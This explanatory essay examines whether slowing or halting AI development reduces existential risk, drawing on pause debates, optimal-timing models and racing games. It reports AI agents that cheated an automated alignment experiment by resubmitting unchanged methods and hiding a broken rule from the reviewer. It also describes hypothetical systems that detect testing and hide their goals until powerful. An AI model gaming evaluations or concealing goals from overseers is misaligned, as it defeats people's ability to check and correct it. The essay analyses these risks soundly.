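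Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which the players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of your safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. In the model, you should still put everything into safety and let the rival win, because a safer rival AI is better for you than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. She says her models probably aren't very good and that plausible changes in the numbers change the results. The result also depends on the rival adopting your safety work. Still, the fact that a rival will build AI anyway is not enough to show that racing is wise.

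Grace points out that a year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. That figure makes delay look better than it is, because very few of those people work on AI safety, and the people trying to make AI more powerful also get the extra year unless the slowdown stops them.

Clumsy regulation would probably slow AI down, but it could slow safety research and medical applications just as much, in which case it would not produce any differential technological development.

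Grace held her own conclusion loosely. She guessed that slowing AI was "probably" right and insisted mainly that people should think about it.

### The case for a halt

Grace thought even a delay of a couple of years might be worth a great effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that is far too short. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky did not sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published by Time that month, he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. AI research had taken more than sixty years to reach that point, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long.

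Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and cannot choose exactly which goals the systems end up with.
2. A superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, and few possible goals leave room for human survival.
3. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.
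4. Nobody has methods reliable enough for that, or knows how long it would take to find them.

If this is right, a slowdown is not enough, because the world would reach the same threshold a few years later, perhaps still without working safety methods. A halt would be safer because it would last until those methods were ready.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). That fourteen-year delay is about half as long as Yudkowsky thought the work might take.

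The argument depends most on the third step. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, developers can learn something about each generation from the failures of the previous one, and a slowdown gives them more time to do so. But lessons from weaker systems may not apply if the first system that can take over behaves very differently from them. For example, it might recognize when developers are testing it and behave well until they stop. Experiments on today's models cannot settle whether the lessons will apply, because none of these models is a superintelligence.

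A halt could also become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett took this danger much more seriously than Grace did. As hardware and algorithms improve, training a dangerous system gets cheaper, so authorities would have to control more and more people to enforce a halt. Supporters can answer that losing AI's benefits permanently is better than extinction. That reply is much stronger for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90% than for someone who puts it at 1%.

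### Objections to a pause

Barnett wrote his essay for a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI. In the same debate, Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that safety research needs advanced models because alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on working systems. She thought that theorizing before such systems existed had achieved little, and that a pause would push researchers back toward that situation by leaving them with outdated models.

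Her objection is stronger against a pause in 2015 than against one now. Researchers still understand existing models poorly, so they would not soon run out of things to study. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns timing. Grace acknowledged that a country or company able to delay for only one year might do better to save that year until its models closely resemble the dangerous ones, when each month of research would teach it more. But nobody knows exactly when that point will come, and a developer that waits may pass it before slowing down.

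Belrose also warned that a pause would favour developers who ignored it. For a voluntary pause, the size of this problem depends on how far ahead the careful developers are. A developer with a one-year lead could pause for three months and stay ahead, but it would lose the lead if it paused for two years. The objection applies much less to a rule that binds every developer. Grace added that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

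Another worry is that people will waste the time gained by delay. Bostrom discussed a version of this in *Superintelligence*, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, lays out the steps. The argument is that society will prepare seriously only once it takes superintelligence seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier would begin with more primitive technology and therefore take longer to succeed, giving people more time to prepare.

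In 2014 this was an argument for proceeding with AI research. By 2026 the large effort existed, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had signed a statement about pacing it. The same reasoning now supports delay, because slowing down would lengthen the period when people are paying attention.

Finally, delaying AI also delays any protection it would provide against other dangers, which is why Bostrom, in 2002, wanted it developed early. Advanced AI might design vaccines against engineered diseases or find flaws in the software that runs power grids. Grace did not answer this argument directly, but she addressed a related worry that slowing AI would deprive people now alive of its life-changing benefits. She thought existing kinds of AI could plausibly help a lot with longevity and other medicine, especially if developers concentrated on narrow medical systems. Some protective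 work could also continue during a pause in training new models, because hospitals and engineers could still use the old ones. But other protective work may need abilities that only later models will have.

### Whether time turns into safety

None of this settles how much safer a year of work makes AI. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which AI did the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, then saw the model's scores on three to five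 tests.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that started at 0.6 and reached 0.8, with a maximum of 1, would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. This stopped them from raising the average by doing very well on one test and neglecting the rest. The evaluation also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

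The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their top methods also improved results on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

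Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a fair contest. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. In 2.4% of 1,601 runs, agents also cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score or by hiding a broken rule from the automated reviewer. The team excluded these runs, but the results would still include any cheating it failed to detect.

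The experiment partly answers Belrose. The agents studied models far from the frontier, and their findings still helped larger models. But the agents themselves ran on a much stronger model. A pause in 2026 would leave safety researchers with good automated assistants, almost none of which existed in 2023. If models keep getting better at research, that is a reason to pause later. The same models can also speed up work on AI capabilities, though, so a slowdown improves safety on balance only if it limits that use and lets safety work continue.

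It is much less clear that the results apply to the problems that worry Yudkowsky. The agents could work quickly because they could test whether each method had helped. When they had only one test to aim at, the improvement did not carry over to others. Anthropic also acknowledges that its behavioural audits are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. A system that hid its goals until it was powerful could still score well on these tests and audits.

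According to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, many of the tasks involved in managing AI risk offer no such test and require the kind of argument used in philosophy or in forecasting future AI. One such task is judging which lines of research are worth pursuing, and AI is not yet good at it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and score the pairs again. They kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs, and estimated that a human researcher would agree with the final preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

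With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the model may have been barely better than guessing. The human figure is not very high either. If experts often disagree about which safety research is promising, some of the time gained by a slowdown will go to research that leads nowhere.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI research more generally. Its benchmark compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers later published in 2026. The AI proposals were much weaker, more because they lacked good concrete approaches than because they missed the important directions. Chen's agents did not have this problem, perhaps because they could try an approach and see its score within hours.

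Another measure of progress is how well developers can show that their own models are safe. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion.

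In October 2026 METR published a review of a report claiming that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

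This is probably the best recent evidence for slowing down. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, they will become less safe as they improve, and a slowdown would preserve that protection for longer. But the review is also discouraging about progress so far, because after years of alignment research, one of the companies that invests most in it still could not demonstrate that its models were aligned.

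### What has to be true for delay to help

Delay lowers the total existential risk only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Preparation can make AI safer.** If alignment is impossible, waiting postpones the catastrophe without preventing it, unless people are willing never to build superintelligence. If alignment is easy, there is little to gain by waiting.
- **People use the time well.** They have to make progress on problems that no benchmark measures, and developers have to adopt what they learn.
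- **Careless developers do not take the lead.** The slowdown has to include everyone close enough to overtake the careful ones, or be shorter than their lead.
- **The world can live safely with the AI it already has.** Otherwise a slowdown prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous.
- **Other dangers do not cancel the gain.** The benefit of better preparation has to exceed the added risk from war, disease and everything else that AI might have helped prevent.
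- **The end of the delay does not undo it.** An overhang of unused computing power could otherwise produce a jump too sudden for anyone to manage.

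## Mathematical models of how long to wait

Waiting to build superintelligence adds background danger but can also make superintelligence safer. A model that assigns a rate to each effect can be used to calculate the best time to wait. Several economists and philosophers have built such models, and their results range from no wait to many decades.

### A worked example

The earlier formula for surviving a delay did not specify how fast preparation makes AI safer. Suppose that preparation shrinks the AI risk, which is *p₀* today, at a rate *k* per year, and let *b* be the yearly background risk from other dangers. If people wait *T* years, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is

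S(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − p₀·e^(−kT))

The benefit of one more year shrinks as the AI risk does, while the background danger stays the same. The best moment to stop waiting is when the two are equal, which happens after

T* = (1/k) · ln(p₀(k + b)/b)

years. If the result is zero or negative, waiting does not help.

If the AI risk starts at 20%, the background risk is 0.1% a year and preparation shrinks the AI risk at a rate of 10% a year, the best wait is about 30 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%. Most of that gain comes in the first ten years, which bring survival to 92%. The assumed numbers here and in the table are illustrative.

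| Background risk per year | Rate at which AI risk shrinks | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | None | 80% |

If safety progress is fast, the wait should be short because the work is soon done. Slower progress calls for a longer wait, unless it is so slow that the background risk grows faster than the AI risk falls. With a background risk of 0.1%, this happens when progress (*k*) is below 0.4% a year. Someone who expects 1% progress should therefore wait most of a century, while someone slightly more pessimistic, who expects less than 0.4%, should not wait at all.

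However, the cutoff depends heavily on the starting risk. If superintelligence built today had a 95% chance of ending in catastrophe, waiting would be worthwhile even if preparation reduced the risk by only 0.01% a year. So people who think catastrophe is nearly certain can favour a very long halt even if they also think alignment research is going badly.

Binder (2021) published essentially this model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) He pointed out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually build superintelligence however dangerous it is, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy humanity. A permanent halt therefore has no chance of success in this model. This conclusion assumes that only superintelligence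 can remove the background risk. If arms control or better vaccines could reduce it, waiting would look much better.

Binder also considered a government that cares mainly about its own survival. At the best moment to build, the remaining AI risk is *b*/(*b* + *k*), which is about 1% in the first row of the table. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would accept an AI risk of about 9%. If someone published a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, this government might build the AI, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to about 1%. Sharing a real safety improvement could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

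The formula treats *k* as constant, but *k* would probably fall over time because research usually gets harder once the easy problems are solved. The formula also assumes that a safe superintelligence would end every other danger, which it might not, and that somebody can choose the date.

### When faster growth lowers the risk

In the worked example, the background risk does not depend on other technology. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let technology change that risk, and they conclude that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

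Their simplest model gives every level of technology its own yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate. Humanity's chance of surviving forever is

S = e^(−X)

where *X* is the hazard rate added up over all future time. If technology must pass through the same levels anyway, moving faster means spending less time at each, so *X* falls. Stopping is fatal in the long run, because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit. Returning to the technology of 1924 might lower the hazard rate at first, they write, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would go wrong. In their terms, this is all state risk.

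Speed helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and the simple model gives no reason to expect that. A second model supplies one by adding a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α makes better technology more dangerous, and β makes safety spending effective. Since β is larger than α, a society that spends all its new wealth on safety can always reduce the danger.

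Whether society will choose to spend enough on safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, but when γ is above 1, wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. People close to the ceiling gain little from more consumption and have a lot to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate then rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

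In one simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% today and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raised that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit is small, but most advocates of slowing technology would expect such a leap to lower the chance of survival.

The result is much less informative about slowing AI alone, because it concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all technology would. They also construct a case in which technology keeps getting more dangerous while safety improves over time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, humanity may survive if technology grows slowly enough, but growing too fast makes catastrophe certain.

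That case is close to what many supporters of an AI slowdown believe, since laws, institutions and a scientific understanding of alignment may all take years to develop, however quickly the models improve. But if AI systems come to do most of the safety research, that research will speed up along with AI, and the case will describe the situation less well.

The danger may also come from making discoveries, as it would if the first superintelligence were the main threat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this step risk, which they call transition risk, by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each discovery is equally dangerous at any speed, and going slower only postpones the danger. If ζ is above 1, making ten years' worth of discoveries in one year increases their total danger, so slowing down helps. With good safety policy, the threshold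 rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), so slowing down helps in fewer cases. The argument that AI is moving too fast for safety work to keep up amounts to a claim that ζ is high for AI, but the model does not establish whether it is.

The assumption that policy will be good may be the least realistic one. *Summary: High risk, low reward* describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection to the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that version the danger came from consumption, but Thorstad thought the worst risks came from technology, which a society might not restrain just because it had become rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism because the danger in it comes from technology. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, raised a problem that remains, which is that a country afraid of being conquered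 may build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

In a version of their paper dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

### What richer and longer lives are worth

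Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for the speed that best protects humanity. A planner might also accept some risk of extinction in exchange for what AI could give people, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with an AI that raises consumption by a rate *g* for every year people run it but also has a chance δ of killing everyone in each of those years. People should keep running it as long as

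δ × v(c) < g

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, because people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point they should switch the AI off.

If growth is 10% a year and extinction risk is 1% a year, people reach that point when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends almost entirely on γ.

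| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead, people in all three rows should never switch the AI on. Doing so would be worthwhile only if a year of life were worth less than five years' consumption, and it is already worth six.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. When society adopts the AI, either everyone dies at once or the benefits last. The table shows the highest extinction risk that people should accept. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

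| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. The model puts no such ceiling on the benefit of longer life. Someone who risks death for a chance to live twice as long is trading years of life for years of life. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

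Many economists consider values of γ above 1 realistic, so the bottom two rows deserve more weight than the top one. But γ and wealth both vary between people. Jones points out that someone in a poor country, for whom extra consumption still matters a lot, could reasonably accept a gamble that a rich person would refuse.

The biggest gap in this model is that it leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further safety work stops helping and only then apply a calculation like his. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds pauses and safety progress to the model. Houlden corrected the work in August 2025 because the program had been selecting the best of the nearby options and missing better ones further away. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice for some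 settings.

Newer models also include spending on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a typical person choosing rationally would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction from transformative AI, and in some cases would prefer never to develop it. In the abstract of their 2026 revision, they say that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety and alignment.

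### Learning about harm before adopting

People can also learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the industries using it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools that adopt language models and cannot remove them after discovering that students learn less.

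An industry should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the rate at which a harmful technology would reveal itself, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 20% chance that it is harmful, and that a harmful technology takes ten years on average to reveal itself. After ten quiet years their estimate should fall to about 8%, and after twenty to about 3%.

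The best policy is to let the industries that could do the least damage adopt the technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later. Private firms adopt too fast because they do not bear all the harm they cause. A separate tax for each industry could correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

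Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except perhaps at the very beginning. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also reduces what people lose by waiting, because the postponed benefits keep growing in the meantime. This conflicts with the common argument that AI's enormous promise is a reason to hurry.

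The case for delay depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harms come to light at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn mainly by using the technology, faster adoption is generally better, because it exposes problems sooner and lets regulators respond.

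Both ways of learning work better for ordinary harms than for loss of control. If an AI tutor is flawed, somebody will notice the bad exam results. But an AI that hid its goals could appear safe for years, so λ would be close to zero and people would learn almost nothing from quiet years. Society also survives the disaster in this model. The results therefore support gradual use of existing AI in schools, media or critical software more directly than a pause in building more capable systems.

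### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom's 2026 paper on optimal timing starts from this loss of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

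The paper's focus on people already alive is what philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom assumes that the average person now has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building now increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

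which holds for any risk of extinction below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the acceptable risk would be 33%.

When people can also wait for AI to become safer, the best delay is

T* = (1/r) · ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

where *p₀* is the AI risk today and *r* is the rate at which it shrinks. The death rate is *m₀* before superintelligence and *m₁* afterwards. The formula has almost the same form as the one in the worked example, but the yearly chance that an individual dies has replaced the yearly chance that humanity is destroyed. Bostrom sets that death rate at 2.5%, which is 25 times the background risk in the main case of the worked example. The table shows some of the waits that Bostrom calculated.

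| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom then varies the assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive future year, the wait grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears. If people are also reluctant to gamble with the life they have, the wait returns to 1.1 years.

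He also splits the delay into two phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once it exists but developers have not yet released it widely, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of rapid progress followed by diminishing returns. In this version it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That conclusion assumes that the burst happens and that developers can stop just before the dangerous step. If they take that step without noticing, as Vinge expected, the pause will come too late.

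The short waits are also partly due to a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying every year, which yields the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. About 170,000 of the world's eight billion people die each day, a death rate of less than 0.8% a year. Using that rate in his formula, with an AI risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, which would shorten the wait a little. Even so, someone who cares only about people alive today could support a delay of several years.

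The best date also differs from person to person. Speed most benefits people who are old or sick or whose lives are going badly, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. Bostrom argues that the best date moves earlier if governments give priority to the worst off. An effective treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence could justify waiting as long as 50 years, because fewer people would die in the meantime. He does not estimate how likely such a treatment is.

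The mathematician Olle Häggström objected strongly to the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this, and worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. The paper he criticizes counts the interests of existing people, including his, so the disagreement is partly about how dangerous AI is and how fast safety can improve, as well as any ethical differences.

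Other readers questioned leaving out future generations. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. The paper draws no policy conclusion from the models alone, and it lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) concerns the opportunity cost of developing technology late. A civilization that spreads through space could contain vastly more lives than have ever existed, and every year of delay loses some of them. If future people count as much as present ones, those losses count against delay. But as Bostrom summarizes the result in his newer paper, even very long delays can be worthwhile from this impersonal point of view if they lower existential risk.

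Suppose that civilization could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years. Any delay that governments could realistically arrange is so short by comparison that only its effect on the chance of survival matters. For this reason, the worked example considers only whether humanity survives.

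The length of the wait therefore varies widely even when the estimates of danger are the same. In each row, AI risk starts at 20% and falls by about 10% a year.

| What the decision-maker counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Years of life of existing people, with Bostrom's death rate | 8 months |
| The same, with years far in the future counting for less | 2.6 years |
| Years of life of existing people, with today's death rate | About 11 years |
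| Humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | About 30 years |

The best length of wait can depend on whether one counts only people now alive or also those who might be born later. If people built superintelligence immediately at a 20% risk, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people alive today would be 1.6 billion. If they waited ten years, ordinary causes would kill about 600 million people, and the remaining AI risk of 7% would bring the expected total to about 1.1 billion. A thirty-year wait would bring it to about 1.9 billion, nearly all from ordinary causes. Of the three options, ten years is therefore best for people now alive. But waiting thirty years would reduce the AI risk to less than 1%, and someone who gives weight to everyone who might be born later could think this justifies the extra 800 million deaths.

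This calculation assumes that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths almost immediately. If new treatments took decades to develop and distribute, most of the people it counts would die even without a delay, so waiting would cause far fewer deaths.

Caring about the distant future can also favour taking more risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI makes people rich but does not lengthen their lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would benefit from longer lives.

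Jones's planner reaches that figure partly by treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but only extinction prevents all future generations from existing. Jones notes that many people think it should count as worse. A planner who agreed with them would accept less risk.

### Numbers nobody has measured

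The models show which quantities most affect the best length of a delay. In the worked example, raising the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year cuts the best wait from 30 years to 8. Raising the initial AI risk from 20% to 40% adds only about 7 years. The length of a delay may therefore depend less on whether the AI risk is 20% or 40% than on how likely nuclear war is.

Nobody knows any of these values well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The estimate is based on the history of natural disasters and the survival of other mammals. If those were the only dangers, the optimal wait in the worked example would be almost a century. The background risk must therefore come almost entirely from human activity, for which there is no comparable record. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a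 year because it is often cited. Jones calls his own values for the yearly risk from AI "completely made up".

The rate of safety progress is even harder to estimate, because *k* measures the change in the probability that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, and no one knows how to convert a better score on a deception test into such a change.

One way to handle this ignorance is to let the launch date depend on test results. Bostrom models a decision-maker who initially thinks the AI risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Safety work gradually lowers the risk, and developers run a new test each time it has fallen by a fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk at that point, so very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly. The best policy in this model is to launch fairly soon if the tests go well and otherwise continue the safety work, which does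 better than fixing any date in advance.

Bostrom acknowledges that such crude tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Following the policy would also mean launching an AI that hid its goals well enough to pass the tests.

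## Game-theory models of racing and restraint

The models of how long to wait assume that one decision-maker can choose the date. In practice, several companies and governments choose separately. Each can argue, as Vinge did, that if it holds back, someone else will build superintelligence first. Game theory makes that argument precise by assigning a payoff to every combination of choices.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

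Suppose two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. Winning alone is worth 1 and sharing the benefits is worth 0.5, while losing the race and suffering a disaster are both worth 0. If both hold back, they share the benefits but still run a 5% risk of disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If only one races, it wins, but its AI causes a disaster with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 1 − *p*. In that case, racing gives the higher expected payoff if *p* is below 52.5%.

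The threshold is that high because a disaster is no worse than coming second under these payoffs. If a disaster is worth −1 instead, mutual restraint is worth 0.425 and racing against a restrained rival is worth 1 − 2*p*, so the threshold falls to 28.75%. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs on either side of that threshold, assuming each has an even chance of winning if both race.

| Choices | 20% risk from racing | 40% risk from racing |
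|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both race | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −0.2 | −0.4 |

At a 20% risk, racing is better for each developer whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back has little value unless someone can enforce it.

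At a 40% risk the game is a stag hunt, like Grace's game about ten units of wealth. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each developer should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Restraint requires less trust when the risk is higher. With these payoffs, a developer should hold back at a 30% risk only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will too, but at a 40% risk 57% is enough.

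Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a more general condition for two countries. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of AGI to the country that builds it first, *B* is its value to the other country, and *c* is the cost to both of rushing. The remaining term, *x*, is the chance that a careful country still beats a racing one. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes stable.

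*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds. The race then becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds a threshold that depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay replies to commentators who think restraint makes sense only if the risk is well over 50%, which would be true only if disaster were less bad than winning is good. One reader pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age might value winning very highly.

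*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A catastrophe would hit both sides equally whoever caused it, so it cancels out when each side compares its options. It also cancels out in the worked example when the rival is racing. Holding back would not prevent a disaster, so racing is better by 0.5 × (1 − *p*) however bad the disaster would be. The size of the disaster deters only a developer who thinks its own restraint could help avert it.

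### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

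A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If μ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by dropping precautions. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the probability of disaster when μ = 2. At that value, differences in ability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

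| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

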